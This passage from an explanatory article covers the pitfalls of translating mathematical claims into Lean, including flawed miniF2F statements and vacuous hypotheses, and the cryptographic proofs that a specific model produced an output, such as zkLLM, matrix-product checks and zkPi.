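The theorem can also be mistranslated. A graph made of a ring of five vertices, each joined to a sixth in the middle, has no three-colouring. Suppose a model translates the claim that it has one into Lean but numbers the colours from 0 to 3, which allows four colours. The Lean statement is then true, because the ring can use three colours and the middle vertex the fourth. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of it, and a careless reader would conclude that the original claim is true.

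Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 and any number divided by zero as 0. A statement may include conditions that nothing can meet, such as a number greater than 3 and less than 2. Any conclusion can then be proved, because there are no cases to check.

Measured error rates depend heavily on the model and the test. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and others had language models translate competition problems for the proof assistant Isabelle and found that 25.3% of the translations were perfect. Today's models are much better, but weak models are not the only source of errors. In 2025 Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh examined miniF2F, a standard set of 488 problems in both English and Lean, and found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of the problems.

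They also tested the complete process, in which one model translates a problem and another proves the translated statement. The best published success rates were 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If these rates had held on the same problems and the errors had been independent, about 67% of problems would have ended with a valid proof of the right statement, but the best result was about 36%. They traced much of the gap to the faulty statements in miniF2F, so a developer who relies on a benchmark's formal statements can badly overestimate a system.

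Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, because the meaning of an ambiguous text may depend on facts that no algorithm can always decide. For example, "the smallest whole-number solution" of an equation has a clear meaning only if the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can determine this for every equation. Their result concerns arbitrary texts and does not give an error rate for ordinary ones. People can often settle the meaning of a particular statement by reading it.

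The Riemann Hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already contained a definition of it. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to prove statements equivalent to the hypothesis. A faulty definition would probably fail this test. A new conjecture, or a requirement in a software contract, usually has no trusted definition to compare with, so someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses.

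### Proofs that a model produced an output

For many AI outputs, there is no formal statement to prove. A cryptographic proof of inference instead certifies that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. This is useful when a company runs a model on its own computers and a customer suspects the company of substituting a cheaper one.

The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The proof for each query then takes four steps.

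1. The company runs the model and records the intermediate values, rounded to whole numbers so that the arithmetic works modulo a prime.
2. It encodes the record as polynomials, as in a PCP, and commits to them with another fingerprint.
3. It computes the checker's random questions by hashing everything it has committed to so far.
4. It answers these questions and attaches short proofs that the answers match the commitments.

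The third step turns an interactive proof into a file that anyone can check. A hash of the record determines the questions, so the company must fix each record before it learns the questions. It could still try many false records until the hash produced favourable questions, so each attempt must have a tiny chance of success, such as one in 2^100. The guarantee therefore holds only against provers with limited computing power.

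Most of the work in a transformer is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. To test whether C = AB for n × n matrices, a checker can pick a random vector r and compare Cr with A(Br). If C is wrong, the two match with probability at most 1/p, where p is the prime modulus. For n = 4,096, standard matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion scalar multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million. Cryptographic systems use a variant, based on the sum-check protocol, in which the checker does not need the matrices.

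Rounding and max(0, x) are more awkward because they are not simple polynomials. The prover has to split the numbers into bits or show that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

The proofs are small but slow to produce. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove the correctness of a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. Running such a model over 2,048 tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^13 multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in roughly a second, so producing the proof takes hundreds of times as long as the run. Newer systems may be faster.

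A checker with access to the model's weights can use a method that takes less computation. The model writes a 1,000-token answer in 1,000 successive passes, but a single pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction at every position. The checker can then compare each token with the prediction made at the previous position. However, different processors round numbers slightly differently, so even an honestly generated answer may not match exactly, and a company that keeps its weights secret cannot allow this check.

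Neither method shows that an output is correct. A cryptographic proof can establish that a model gave 51 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, even though the correct answer is 53. Similarly, a proof that an AI grader accepted a solution doesn't show that the solution is sound.

The proof does establish the answer if the program it covers is an exact checker, such as the Bézout test for the greatest common divisor or the Lean kernel. In 2024 Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built zkPi, a system that proves someone has a valid Lean proof of a theorem without revealing the proof. A company with a Lean proof of a result like the one on Yang–Mills theory could, in principle, use such a system to convince outsiders while keeping the proof secret, as long as both sides agreed on the formal statement.
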